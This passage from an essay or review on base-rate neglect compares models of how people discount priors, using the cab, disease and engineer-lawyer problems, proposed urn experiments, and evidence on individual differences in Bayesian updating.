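We can still ask how much of the classic errors each curve could produce if people gave the evidence its full weight. The disease problem in the next table is the mammogram problem. For the engineers and lawyers, the table shows how many times higher the odds of "engineer" should be when 70% of the group are engineers than when 30% are.

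| Problem | Bayes | Constant d = 0.6 | Linear compression | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab, prior 15% | 41% | 59% | 58% | 80% (commonest answer) |
| Disease, prior 1% | 8% | 35% | 61% | 70–80% (most of Eddy's physicians) |
| Engineers, priors 30% and 70% | 5.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.2 times (group averages) |

Measured in log odds, constant discounting accounts for 40% of the distance from the correct answer to the usual error in the cab problem, about half in the disease problem (taking 75% as the usual answer), and 45% in the engineer problem. Linear compression accounts for 38%, 82% and 36%, respectively. It does clearly better only in the disease problem, which is the only one with a very extreme prior.

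This advantage depends on how strong each distortion is, and 0.6 and 30% are only examples. When Benjamin and colleagues restrict the pooled data to experiments that rewarded accuracy, the average d falls from 0.61 to 0.43, with a standard error of 0.09. At 0.43, constant discounting gives 65% for the cab, 54% for the disease and a factor of 2.1 for the engineers. It then does better than 30% compression on two of the problems and nearly as well on the third.

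Stronger compression would also bring the answers closer, but to match the factor of 1.2 for the engineers, people would have to move every prior seven eighths of the way to 50%. They would treat 30% as 47.5% and 1% as 44%, so d would be 0.12 at 30% and 0.05 at 1%. People who did this would barely use any prior, so it would be misleading to call the problem insensitivity to *extreme* priors. The factor of 1.2 pools several sketches, though, so it may understate how much people used the base rate.

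Underinference makes both curves fit answers to the cab problem less well. In Benjamin's pooled data, the average exponent on the likelihood ratio is 0.70 when people see a single signal. If the same exponent applied to the witness's report, constant discounting would give only 48% and compression 47%, not far above the correct answer.

So neither curve, at its example strength, can explain the most common answer to the cab problem or the small effect of the base rate on judgments about engineers. In both cases people nearly or completely ignored priors that were not very extreme. Insensitivity to extreme priors could still add to the error in the disease problem, where compression produces most of the error. But the inverse fallacy would explain the physicians' answers without any distortion of the prior.

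### When confirmation works against neglect

Benjamin suggests another reason why neglect might be more visible at extreme priors. People sometimes overweight evidence that supports what they already believe and underweight evidence against it. Benjamin calls this error prior-biased inference, and it is part of what psychologists call confirmation bias. It tends to hide base-rate neglect. Benjamin conjectures that prior-biased inference has the stronger effect when the prior is near 50%, and that base-rate neglect has the stronger effect when the prior is extreme. As of 2018, Benjamin knew of no study that had directly examined how the two interact.

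The conjecture doesn't require d to fall. Suppose a person has a constant d of 0.6, but raises the exponent on the likelihood ratio from 1 to 1.3 whenever the evidence supports the hypothesis they favour. If the likelihood ratio is 4, the extra 0.3 adds 0.42 to their log odds. The loss from discounting the prior is 0.4 times its log odds, which is zero at a prior of 50% and grows as the prior becomes more extreme. The two errors cancel at a prior of 74%. Below that, the person ends up too confident, and above it not confident enough. From a prior of 60% they reach 89% instead of the correct 86%, and from 90% they reach 96% instead of 97%. A researcher who ignored the extra weight on supporting evidence would conclude that the person gave moderate priors too much weight and extreme priors too little.

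This depends on the extra weight being the same for every prior on the favoured side. Benjamin also describes a version in which the extra weight grows in proportion to the prior's log odds. The conjecture fails in that version because the gain from confirmation and the loss from discounting grow together, so the strength of the evidence, not how extreme the prior is, determines which is larger.

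An early experiment fits better with the weight on a prior growing as the prior becomes more extreme. In 1967, Gordon Pitz, Leslie Downing and Helen Reinhold showed 30 people several batches of chips from one of two bags that were equally likely at the start. People responded more to batches that supported their current belief than to batches that opposed it, and according to Benjamin the difference grew as their beliefs became more extreme. With weakly informative chips, they often overreacted to supporting evidence when their beliefs were already extreme, whereas they underreacted to it when their beliefs were nearly even. If the weight on a prior fell as the prior became more extreme, we would, if anything, expect the reverse.

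However, the priors in that experiment were people's own earlier answers, which they may have felt committed to. Pitz tested this in 1969 and found that the bias towards supporting evidence almost disappeared when people could not see their previous answer or reported a belief only at the end. But Beach and Wise found in the same year that reporting along the way made almost no difference. People may feel much less committed to a base rate they are given.

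The median answers in Griffin and Tversky's experiment, which used stated priors, only partly support the conjecture. At a prior of 90%, they were all below the correct answers, as expected if neglect dominates there. But at a prior of 67%, people were also underconfident with every sample. Three more heads multiplied their odds by 9 at the 90% prior, but by only 4 at the 67% prior, the same factor as at even priors. So there is no sign of extra weight on supporting evidence at the moderate prior, where the conjecture most depends on it.

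Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether prior-biased inference occurs at all. Benjamin cites one by Charness and Dave (2017) that found it together with base-rate neglect, and two that looked for it and did not find it. In two older experiments by DuCharme and Peterson, people responded more strongly to evidence against their current belief than to evidence for it.

### An experiment that would settle the shape

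A decisive test would use extreme priors in the design of the engineers and lawyers comparison, in which the evidence cancels out. Suppose a computer draws a card from a pack of 1,000 and picks bag A if the card is marked, and bag B otherwise. Participants are told that 100, 10 or 1 of the cards are marked, so the prior for bag A is 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Bag A contains 80 red balls in 100 and bag B contains 4, so one red ball has a likelihood ratio of 20. The table shows the probability of bag A after a red ball under the curves from earlier sections.

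| Prior | Bayes | Constant d = 0.6 | Linear compression | Pull that fades near 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 84% | 85% | 77% |
| 1% | 17% | 56% | 79% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 78% | 3% |

The curves are within eight percentage points of one another at a prior of 10%, but range from 3% to 78% at a prior of 0.1%. The test does not require people to use the red ball correctly, as long as they use it the same way at each prior. When the prior falls from 1% to 0.1%, a Bayesian's odds fall by a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 4 under constant discounting and only 5% under linear compression.

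Since the coin experiment suggests people use the same evidence differently at different priors, the researchers should repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger evidence. If the factor changes with the evidence, no curve that depends on the prior alone can be right. They should also include even priors to measure underinference, and the matching high priors of 90%, 99% and 99.9% to detect a p₀ away from 50%. Finally, they should draw balls that support the more likely bag as well as balls that contradict it, which would separate a falling d from prior-biased inference.

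Two further conditions would show whether people misjudge an extreme prior before they update. In one, people would state the probability of bag A after seeing only the number of marked cards. In the other, they would first see a ball of a colour equally common in both bags. If they say 0.1% in the first and 10% in the second, they understood the prior and then failed to use it.

Studies also need care in how they collect answers and pay for them. Holt and Smith (2009), in *An update on Bayesian updating*, varied how extreme the prior was and paid people using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which does not depend on their attitudes to risk. In a typical version, a person states the chance that the computer picked bag A, and the computer then draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than the stated chance, the person plays a lottery with the random number as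 the percentage chance of winning a prize. Otherwise, they win the same prize if the bag was A. Overstating the chance means sometimes turning down a better lottery, and understating it means sometimes accepting a worse one, so honesty gives the best chance of winning.

Under this procedure, an error loses a person, on average, a share of the prize equal to half the square of the error. With a $10 prize, someone who says 56% when the right answer is 17% loses about 76 cents on average, while someone who says 1% when the right answer is 0.1% loses less than a twentieth of a cent. Payment therefore gives people almost no reason to be careful about very small probabilities, so worthless evidence combined with extreme priors is a poor test on its own. Strong evidence against the prior is better because it puts many of the predicted answers in the middle of the scale, where errors are costly and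 whole percentages are precise enough. For the remaining answers, people should be able to enter fractions of a percent or odds such as "1 in 1,000".

Each person should see all the priors. This would draw extra attention to the prior, which would help here because someone who ignores the prior altogether would answer 95% in every row of the table, and we would learn nothing about the curve from those answers. The extra attention would be a drawback in a study of how common neglect is.

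## Whether the distortion enters when people read the prior, combine it or state an answer

Even if we knew the shape of the curve, we would not know at which step the distortion enters. People might misjudge a prior when they read it, so that 1% seems like about 6%. They might read the 1% correctly but underweight it when they combine it with the evidence. Or they might do both steps correctly but avoid stating an answer near 0% or 100%.

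Suppose the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20 and a person makes only one of these errors, with the same exponent of 0.6 as before. If the error is in reading or combining, the ​prior odds are raised to the power 0.6. If it is in answering, the final odds are.

| What the person sees | Bayes | Error in reading | Error in combining | Error in answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prior of 1%, no evidence | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
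| Even priors and the evidence | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| A prior of 1% and the evidence | 17% | 56% | 56% | 28% |

Ordinary tests of base-rate neglect resemble the bottom row, where misreading the prior and combining it wrongly with the evidence lead to the same answer. Asking people for the prior alone separates these two errors, and giving them the evidence with even priors reveals errors in stating an answer.

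### Repeating a prior and using it

When Kahneman and Tversky asked for the prior alone in the engineers and lawyers experiment, people answered with the stated 30% or 70%. If they had distorted the priors as either example curve predicts, they would have said 36% to 38% in the 30% group and 62% to 64% in the 70% group.

The uninformative sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, as able, motivated and popular with colleagues. It led to a median answer of 50% at both base rates. Benjamin concludes from the two results that updating triggers base-rate neglect.

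The result for Dick has replicated less consistently than the result for informative sketches. Benjamin lists two later studies that also found neglect after a useless description, four in which people repeated the base rate, and two in which the result depended on details such as the instructions and the choice of participants. When a useless description has an effect, it is in the direction of neglect. But an answer of 50% can also mean "I can't tell", and some participants may have assumed that the researchers included the sketch for a reason.

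People's accurate answers when they had no description are stronger evidence, but they rule out misreading only in a narrow sense, because a person can copy 30% from the page without any feeling for how much 30% is. If the noise arises when people work out what a figure implies, a noise theory would predict accurate copying and inaccurate use, as Kahneman and Tversky found. But noise in using a prior would then be very hard to distinguish from an error in combining it. To tell them apart, researchers would need a task in which people have to use a prior without combining it with anything.

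One can make a similar reply based on attention. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) models people as starting with an expectation drawn from experience and adjusting it only partially, depending on how much attention they pay to each feature of the problem. The paper uses this model to explain why people misjudge the strength of signals. If the model also applies to priors, people would take in a base rate well when it is the only feature of a problem and poorly when a sketch or a witness competes with it for attention.

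### Updating on nothing

Troutman and Shanteau's 1977 experiments come closest to isolating the act of updating. In one, box A held 70 red, 30 white and 50 blue beads, box B held 30 red, 70 white and 50 blue, and the two boxes were equally likely. After seeing two beads that favoured box A, people gave it an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then drew a sample containing no beads and asked again. The average fell by three points, with a standard error of one point, to 66.9%.

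In log odds, the second answer corresponds to a d of 0.84, close to the 0.9 in Benjamin's pooled data for sequences of samples. The drop can't be explained by misjudged evidence, because there was no evidence, or by a reluctance to give extreme answers, because the same people had just said 69.9%.

When the empty sample came first, the average answer was 50%. Benjamin takes this to show that people understood the sample was uninformative. This is weak evidence, because someone who discounted the prior at every update would also have stayed at 50%, where there is nothing to discount.

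A noisy memory of the earlier belief could produce the same drop. The experiment therefore shows that a belief can lose weight after a person has formed and stated it, but not whether the cause is a faulty updating rule or a noisy memory.

Troutman and Shanteau's other uninformative samples, all blue beads or one red bead and one white, moderated people's beliefs more than the empty sample did. LaBella and Koehler failed to reproduce these effects in 2004 when people received the samples one after another. But when people received all the beads together, adding a mixed pair did weaken their conclusions.

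Such samples might change beliefs for reasons other than discounting. Two red beads make a sample that is 100% red, and adding a red and a white one lowers the share to 75%, which matters to people who judge by proportions. People who favour box A may also give the red bead more weight than the white one, which would have the opposite effect. An empty sample avoids both problems, but LaBella and Koehler did not use one. The cleanest evidence that updating by itself weakens a prior therefore comes only from Troutman and Shanteau, and the failed replication concerns the less clean part of their work.

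In the dilution effect, useless information weakens the conclusion people draw from useful information. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues report in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* that the effect has appeared in a variety of tasks, and that researchers have taken it as evidence that people combine information badly. That interpretation holds only if people recognize that the extra information is useless. If they mistake it for slight evidence against the conclusion, they may still be combining the information correctly as they understand it.

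### Judging the pieces separately

Researchers in the 1960s tried another way to isolate the combining step. They asked people how strong each piece of evidence was, applied Bayes' rule to those judgments, and compared the result with the conclusion the same people reached on their own. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviews these studies, whose settings ranged from simulated military intelligence to medical diagnosis. In all of them, the calculated conclusions were closer to the correct ones than people's own. That looks like an error in combining, but Benjamin warns that people's judgments of strength also contain errors, so applying Bayes' rule to them gives an unreliable standard.

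Two experiments from 1968, with 24 and 17 participants, suggest an error in reading instead. People estimated how often each possible sample would come from each urn, and their estimates were too low for common samples and too high for rare ones. Their conclusions about which urn had produced a sample were then close to what Bayes' rule gives for those estimates. So people can misread evidence and still reason consistently from it. But the urns were equally likely in both experiments, so there was no informative prior for people to misread or combine with the evidence.

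### Reluctance to give extreme answers

Extreme-belief aversion is a reluctance to hold or state beliefs near certainty. It could look like base-rate neglect when the prior makes the correct answer extreme, and like underinference when the evidence makes it extreme. It could also explain why people seem to underuse large samples more than small ones, since larger samples usually justify more extreme conclusions.

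Du Charme's experiments provide the strongest evidence that the distortion enters when people state an answer. People saw a series of numbers and revised their odds on which of two bell-shaped distributions was producing them. When the correct log odds were between −1 and +1, their answers matched Bayes' rule almost exactly. Beyond that range, their answers were less extreme than the rule requires. The pattern was much the same after a single number, when people had no earlier evidence to combine with it. It also didn't change in a second experiment, which varied how familiar and how informative the distributions were.

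Du Charme argues that the older explanations cannot account for this. If people misread evidence or combined it wrongly, they should make errors throughout the range, and neither explanation gives a reason why the errors should always be on the cautious side.

The answer scale also affects how extreme people's answers are. In the third experiment of *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), people gave less extreme answers as probabilities, which stop at 0 and 1, than as odds or log odds, which have no limit in at least one direction. A belief can't depend on the scale later used to report it, so at least part of the shortfall must arise when people state their answers. Benjamin treats this as a separate effect, because Du Charme's participants still fell short when they answered in odds, which have no upper limit.

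In *Further perceptions of probability*, Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024) examine a different kind of task, in which people track a probability that may change over time. They report that accurate step-by-step updating depends on the response mode and on what people know about the task beforehand.

One of Du Charme's results doesn't fit a simple aversion to certainty. When Du Charme set prior odds other than even, the range in which people answered accurately moved to centre on the new prior. People who started well away from even odds therefore answered accurately as long as the evidence did not take them far from their starting point. Within that range they gave the prior its full weight (d = 1). They resisted large changes of belief, which is underinference rather than base-rate neglect. This is compatible with the abstract of Phillips and Edwards's paper, which reports that people's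 caution in revising their beliefs did not depend on the prior.

### Equal posteriors, unequal answers

Extreme-belief aversion cannot be the only error, because people would then give the same answer to any two problems with the same correct posterior, whatever combination of prior and evidence produced it. In the four coin problems with correct answers of 90% to 93%, the median answers ranged from 60% to 90%.

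Answers can differ in this way even when only the evidence varies. In a related experiment without informative priors, people gave less extreme answers after ten heads in 17 spins than after three heads in three spins, although the correct posterior is the same.

Du Charme's version, in which people resist moving far from the prior, does not fit these results either. Six heads are weak evidence, well within the range where Du Charme's participants were accurate, so this version predicts that people given a prior of 90% would answer about 95%. Their median answer was 70%. Nine heads are strong evidence and should have produced a larger shortfall, but when the priors were even, the median answer was 90%, not far below the correct 96%.

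An aversion to certainty also doesn't explain the classic demonstrations of base-rate neglect, in which people's answers are too confident in the wrong direction. It can pull an answer toward 50%, but can't push it past 50% or away from it. In the cab problem, the correct answer is 41% and the usual answer is 80%. In the coin experiment, people with a prior of 10% who saw nine heads gave a median answer of 85%, when the correct answer was 74%.

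People may still be reluctant to state extreme answers. Benjamin thinks this reluctance probably contributes to biased updating and that experimenters need to allow for it. It matters most when the prior and the evidence agree, because the correct answer is then more extreme than either would justify alone.

### One source of information or two

Agranov and Reshidi (2025), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, tested whether people's errors begin when they have a second piece of information. They recruited 1,202 people online and assigned about 100 to each of 12 versions of a task. In each of 20 rounds, people judged how likely a project was to be a success, then learned whether it was. More accurate answers raised some participants' chance of a $20 bonus.

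In one version, which used the numbers of the cab problem, 85% of the projects were failures and a test with 80% accuracy reported a success. Other versions made success and failure equally likely and replaced the prior with a second test, which had 85% accuracy and reported a failure, while the 80% accurate test still reported a success. The two problems have the same answer under Bayes' rule, because an 85% accurate report of failure raises the probability of failure from 50% to 85%. Four further versions used accuracies of 95% and 85%. The table gives the average probability of success when the two items disagreed.

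| | 85% against 80% | 95% against 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 41% | 23% |
| Prior, then test | 64% | 62% |
| Stronger test, then weaker test | 61% | 64% |
| Weaker test, then stronger test | 32% | 25% |
| Both tests at once | 42% | 33% |

When the tests came one at a time, people also gave an answer after the first test, and the median answer was exactly right in every version. After a 95% accurate report of failure, almost 80% of answers put the chance of success at exactly 5%. People answered on a slider that showed no marker until they clicked on it, so that no starting position would influence them (Agranov and Reshidi 2026, online appendix).

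People were therefore willing to give an answer near certainty. When the weaker test then contradicted the first one, their average answer rose from about 5% to 64%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 23%. They didn't have to remember the first result, because the interface showed it while they answered. An average of 64% corresponds to a d of 0.40 for a belief that most of them had stated correctly moments before. This is the best evidence that people start to underweight the prior after they have read it and before they worry about how extreme their answer looks.

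As with the engineers and lawyers, the first answers show that people can state an extreme probability, but not that they grasp what it implies. With even priors, the correct answer after one test is either the test's accuracy or 100% minus it, so people could get 5% from the number on the screen with almost no thought. Agranov and Reshidi left cases where the two items agreed out of their main analysis, because the correct answers were so close to zero that there was little room to err below them. The main results therefore don't show whether people hesitate to reach near-certainty by combining items.

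A prior and an equivalent test had nearly the same effect. The differences between the second and third rows of the table (64% against 61%, and 62% against 64%) could easily be due to chance. On average, people neglected the earlier information whether it was a base rate or a test result, which counts against the idea that people neglect base rates because they are statistics about a group.

Timing made a much larger difference. When the tests arrived together, neglect disappeared in the easier problem and shrank in the harder one. Agranov and Reshidi attribute 86% of base-rate neglect in the easier problem, and 78% in the harder one, to the order in which information arrives. But the original cab problem puts everything on one page and still produces severe neglect, so the base rate arriving earlier can't fully explain it. Perhaps people also compare two tests directly when they see them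 side by side, but don't do this with a base rate and a witness's report.

People could also average 42% without using Bayes' rule. Someone might reason that the two tests nearly cancel out, start at 50%, add 80 points for one test and subtract 85 for the other. That gives 45%, which is close to the correct 41%. With accuracies of 95% and 85%, the same method gives 40%, but the correct answer is 23%. Across six pairs of accuracies, with 599 people, the best-fitting mixture of the two methods put 42% of the weight on Bayes' rule and the rest on this sum. The mixture predicts 43% and 33% for the two problems in the table, very close to the actual averages.

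Agranov and Reshidi trace the error to the curvature of Bayes' rule. Tests with 85% and 80% accuracy differ by five points, as do tests with 97% and 92%. But if the two tests disagree and neither outcome was more likely beforehand, the weaker test has a 41% chance of being right in the first pair and 26% in the second. A five-point advantage counts for more near certainty, and people adjust too little for this. In their data, each extra point between the two accuracies added about 1.6 points to the average error, and each extra point on both accuracies added about half a point. This insensitivity to extreme probabilities affects strong test results as well as priors, and it appears only when people have to weigh two things against each other.

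### Whether noise explains the same errors

If people's errors came from a noisy sense of how strong a signal is, the same signal should seem equally strong with or without an informative prior. When Agranov and Reshidi estimated the noise model of Augenblick and colleagues on their own data, the results implied that people treated an 80% accurate test as about 76% accurate when it was the first thing they learned, and about 92% accurate when it followed a prior. The second figure assumes that people gave the prior its full weight, so it may instead reflect neglect of the prior. Either way, a fixed misreading of the test's strength can't produce both figures.

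They also reanalysed 2,866 answers from Enke and Graeber's bag experiment and found that people's stated doubt, or cognitive uncertainty, could not account for the pattern. Errors still grew with the strength of the prior and the signal, and with the difference between them, after the researchers controlled for this doubt. The same held separately among answers given with low, medium and high doubt. People did not report more doubt when the information was stronger, and they reported less when the prior and signal were further apart, although their errors were larger there. Many people therefore seem to have been confident in wrong answers. This weakens the case for noise that people are aware of, but it doesn't rule out noise they don't notice, which would not show up in their stated doubt.

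In the same data, people answered 56% on average when a signal of 70% accuracy opposed a 70% prior, and 53% when both were 90%. The correct answer is 50% in both cases, so they gave the prior and the signal almost equal weight. Their average answer for the less likely bag was 43% when a 70% signal opposed a 90% prior, and 37% when a 90% signal opposed a 70% prior. The correct answer in these two cases is 21%.

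In the last case the prior was the weaker item. If discounting the prior had been their only error, people would have answered below 21%. They underused the stronger item in both cases, and changing which item was the prior shifted the answer by just six points. A simple average of the two probabilities gives 40% in both problems, within three points of what people said. In these data, a faulty way of combining the two items explains more than any special tendency to underuse priors, and the order effect is much smaller than in Agranov and Reshidi's experiment.

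The distortion also depends on which question people answer. The abstract of *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports that people underreacted to signals when judging which underlying state they were in, but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting future outcomes. The researchers attribute the gap largely to people using different simplifying rules of thumb for the two questions. If people had simply misread the signals, the same error would have appeared in both answers.

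### Separating the stages

Most of this evidence suggests that the distortion enters when people combine the prior with other information, if combining includes noise that arises only when people use a prior. When the correct answer is extreme, stating it adds a further, smaller error, which depends partly on the response scale. Misreading a printed prior has the least support as an explanation, but misperception remains a serious possibility for priors that people have to estimate or remember.

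To separate the stages properly, an experiment would have to stop people from copying numbers. A computer could show a picture of the 1,000 cards, with the marked ones scattered among them, long enough for people to form an impression but not to count. On separate occasions, the same person would state the chance of bag A from the picture alone, from a red ball when the bags are equally likely, and from the picture and a red ball together. On another occasion, they would enter a prior and a strength of evidence for the computer to combine.

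With ten marked cards and a likelihood ratio of 20, the correct final answer is 17%. A person who says 6% from the picture alone has misjudged the prior or is avoiding an extreme answer. A person who says 1% for the picture and 95% for the ball, but 56% for both, has combined them incorrectly, and the computer's answer from their two numbers would be right. The researchers could detect errors in stating an answer by including a picture with 168 marked cards and no ball, for which the correct answer is also 17%. Half the participants should answer in odds, to show how much the results depend on the response scale.

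Each person should make two separate judgments of every picture, so that the researchers can measure the random errors in people's stated priors and correct for them. Without that correction, comparing final answers with stated priors makes d look too low, even if people combine the prior with the evidence perfectly.

The design should also vary whether the picture appears before, after or beside the ball. People who mainly neglect whatever came first would neglect the ball when the picture came last. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, examines the related assumption that people treat their latest belief as a complete summary of what they have learned. This assumption often fails, since people reach quite different final beliefs when they have to work from that belief alone. In the picture experiment, some participants should therefore see only their own earlier answer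 when the ball appears, while others see the picture again. If d is higher with the picture in view, part of the apparent error in combining comes from people no longer having the prior clearly in mind.

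## Whether the average answer describes anyone

Most of the results so far are averages or medians over many people. A pooled d of about 0.6, as in Benjamin's data, could mean that a typical person gives a prior 60% of its proper weight. It could also come from a group where some people use the prior fully, others ignore it, and few are in between. The difference matters most for extreme priors, because averaging can make d appear to fall toward the extremes even when each person's d is constant.

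### How averaging can imitate insensitivity

In this invented example, half the people who answer the cab problem are perfect Bayesians and the other half ignore the base rate. The witness is 80% accurate, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The last column shows what people would say if they all used linear compression instead, at the earlier strength of 30%.

| Green cabs | Bayesian half | Half who ignore the prior | Average | d implied by the average | If everyone compressed |
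|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 80% | 72% | 0.55 | 69% |
| 15% | 41% | 80% | 61% | 0.55 | 58% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% | 42% | 0.37 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 80% | 40% | 0.26 | 42% |

At every prior, d is 1 for the Bayesians and 0 for the others, so nobody treats extreme priors differently from moderate ones. Yet the d implied by the average answer falls by more than half. A researcher who had only the averages could hardly tell this group from one in which everyone compressed the prior, because the two groups' average answers never differ by more than three percentage points.

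The people who ignore the prior add 40 points to the average no matter how rare Green cabs are, so the average can't drop below 40%. An individual who averages probabilities looks insensitive to extreme priors for much the same reason, but here only the researcher is averaging.

If only one person in ten ignores the prior and the rest are Bayesian, the average answer implies a d of 0.91 when 15% of cabs are Green, 0.75 at 1% and 0.55 at 0.1%. When the evidence is worthless, the average fits the compression formula exactly. For example, if 30% of people answer 50% and the other 70% repeat the prior p, the average answer is 0.7p + 0.15.

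Researchers can keep d from falling by converting each answer to log odds before averaging. In the half-and-half group, that gives a d of 0.5 at every prior, although this still describes nobody in the group. Answers of 0% and 100% need special treatment because their log odds are infinite. Medians are no safer than averages. If 55% of the group ignored the prior, the median answer would be 80% at every prior and d would be 0, but if 45% did, the median would be the Bayesian answer and d would be 1.

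Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment, which gave the most direct hint of a falling d, used medians. When the prior was 10% and five of ten spins came up heads, the median answer was 23%. If everyone had either repeated the prior or said 50%, the median would have been 10%, 50% or, in an exact tie, 30%. Those two answers alone therefore can't explain the result, though a nearly even split with some scatter around each could.

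Comparing only average answers would also mislead researchers in the card experiment proposed earlier, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. At a prior of 1%, the half-and-half group would average 56%, the same as if everyone had a d of 0.6. At 0.1%, the group would average 49%, whereas a constant d of 0.6 would give 24%. The researchers would wrongly conclude that people had become less sensitive to the prior.

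### People who use base rates and people who don't

Groups like these seem to exist. Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* that almost all the evidence for neglect comes from problems with an extremely low base rate, a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. They tested people on a broader range of problems and fitted models to each participant's answers separately.

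The familiar patterns of neglect also appeared when priors were not extreme. This counts against the idea that extreme priors are the main source of the error, since people should then do much better with moderate ones.

Participants differed greatly in how much they used the base rate, and the distribution had two peaks. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely and was best fitted by a linear additive model. The other took it almost entirely into account and was best fitted by a Bayesian model. An average over all participants would suggest partial use of the base rate, which was not typical of either group.

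The split into two groups is better supported than the choice of model for the people who neglect base rates. The preprint abstract of *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* also reports the split, but there the best model overall was a version of Bayes' rule with "too conservative" priors, closely followed by the additive model. If "conservative" means that people pull priors toward the middle, the best model was a form of compression. The two models are hard to tell apart for someone who barely uses the base rate. If an additive model gives the base rate almost no weight, or a compression model moves every prior almost to 50%, the predicted answer hardly depends on the base rate.

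Shavit notes that El-Gamal and Grether had already classified people in 1995 by whether they neglected or overused the prior. In Beucler (2025), participants who had to weigh a stereotype against a base rate fell into three clusters: the stereotype dominated for 54%, the base rate dominated for 17%, and 28% used both in a more balanced way. Their confidence and response times also differed in line with these patterns, which suggests that the clusters reflect real differences in how people approached the problems.

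People may also differ in what they understand, which a single weight can't show. Stengård, Juslin and van den Berg (2022), in *How Deep Is Your Bayesianism?*, used three tasks that required people to combine prior information with new data. Even with lenient scoring, only 58% of participants saw that they needed to consider both. 25% saw that they should give more weight to whichever was more precise, and 12% solved the tasks that required them to avoid the inverse fallacy. Someone who doesn't see that the prior matters might have the same d as someone who sees it but can't do the calculation, but they would need different help.

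### A model that predicts the average and no one in it

In *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023) examined the shape of the distribution of answers. Answers to a problem should form a single peak if everyone follows one process with some random variation, but several peaks if people use different rules. The distributions, from both laypeople and professionals, gave little support to any of the single-process theories they tested.

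They then simulated people who used different rules and fitted single-process models to the results. The additive model best fitted the aggregate data and best predicted new aggregate data, but it failed to predict any single respondent's answers. Researchers often test models on new data to rule out those that fit only because they are flexible, but this test doesn't rule out a model that matches the average and no individual. A weighted sum can predict average answers well because an average over people with different rules is a weighted sum of their answers.

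This weakens any case for additive combining that rests on averages. It weakens Juslin and colleagues' case less, because they fitted their model to each student separately. But a student might use different rules on different problems, and fitting a sum to all of that student's answers would then blend the rules in the same way. Many answers simply repeated a number from the problem, which is what such rules often produce.

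Woike and colleagues also collected more than 10,000 answers from earlier studies, given by 4,188 people to 106 problems. A "toolbox" of Bayes' rule and five simpler rules matched 64% of the answers. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because people favour round numbers and the problems contain many of them.

Stengård and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence for heuristic models. The disagreement may come partly from the data. Woike and colleagues used a collection with only about two and a half answers per person, which is enough to show that an answer matches a rule but not that the person uses the rule consistently. However, they also ran three experiments of their own, in which they measured response times and asked people how they had reached their answers.

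### Individual weights in an urn task

Stories about cabs and diseases may encourage people to ignore base rates altogether, so a split might be less visible in abstract problems. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, gave 291 people an urn task. A computer picked one of two boxes of red and blue balls and drew one ball from it. The chance of picking the left box and the share of red balls in each box could each be any multiple of 10% from 10% to 90%, which makes 729 combinations. Each person saw 30 of these and judged how likely it was that the ball came from the left box, once if the ball was red and once if it was blue.

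When the prior wasn't 50%, 12% of the answers matched Bayes' rule, 5% matched complete neglect of the prior, 25% fell between those two values, and 57% fell outside them. These are shares of answers, not of people. About 19% of all answers repeated the prior, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect.

A careful person can give an answer outside the range. Suppose the prior is 30% and the ball has a likelihood ratio of 4, so that Bayes' rule gives 63% and complete neglect gives 80%. Someone who gives the prior its full weight but underuses the ball, with an exponent of 0.7 on the likelihood ratio, would answer 53%. If the prior were 70% instead, the same person would answer 86%, which would count as partial neglect of the prior because it falls between the 80% of complete neglect and the Bayesian 90%. Sorting answers by range therefore has the same weakness as calculating d without allowing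 for underinference.

When Kong and colleagues estimated d for each person, the average was 0.45, and the distribution had three peaks, at about 0, 0.6 and 1. The peak at 0.6 is the best sign in these data that some individuals partially discount the prior. But people who sometimes use the prior fully and sometimes ignore it would also have intermediate estimates of d.

The other two peaks are harder to interpret than they look, because Kong and colleagues' estimates assumed that people used the ball correctly. Someone who ignores the ball and always repeats the prior gets a d of about 1, the same as a perfect Bayesian, because the errors from ignoring the ball have no systematic connection with the prior. Someone who answers 50% every time gets a d of about 0. Since more answers repeated the prior than matched Bayes' rule, the peak at 1 may include many people who did not use Bayes' rule.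 To distinguish them from Bayesians, researchers would have to estimate a second exponent for each person's use of the ball.

Complete neglect was much rarer here than in Bar-Hillel's cab problem. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because they used many combinations of numbers instead of a few known to provoke neglect, and described boxes and balls instead of telling a story. So when d differs between tasks, the share of people who ignore the prior may have changed, rather than each person's weight on the prior changing gradually.

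Experience may work partly in the same way. In *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, medical workers with more experience were less likely to ignore base rates completely, and they adjusted their estimates more when the base rate changed. Workers in other fields showed no such difference.

Weights also differ between people when the prior is their own earlier belief. In the bead task run by Ashinoff and colleagues, people generally underweighted what they had believed before the latest bead, but the amount varied substantially. People with lower weights also tended to let recent beads affect their final answers more (a correlation of −0.60). Some of that correlation is expected because both measures come from the same answers, but it suggests that the weights captured something real about each person. The pooled d of 0.9 for sequences of samples may therefore average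 over real differences between people too.

### Asking for more than one number

A single probability gives little information about how someone reached it. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) asked people for whole distributions instead. In the main condition of their first experiment, 107 people saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips. They adjusted 11 bars to show how likely they thought each percentage of red chips was, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They then saw four red chips and one blue one, and adjusted the bars again.

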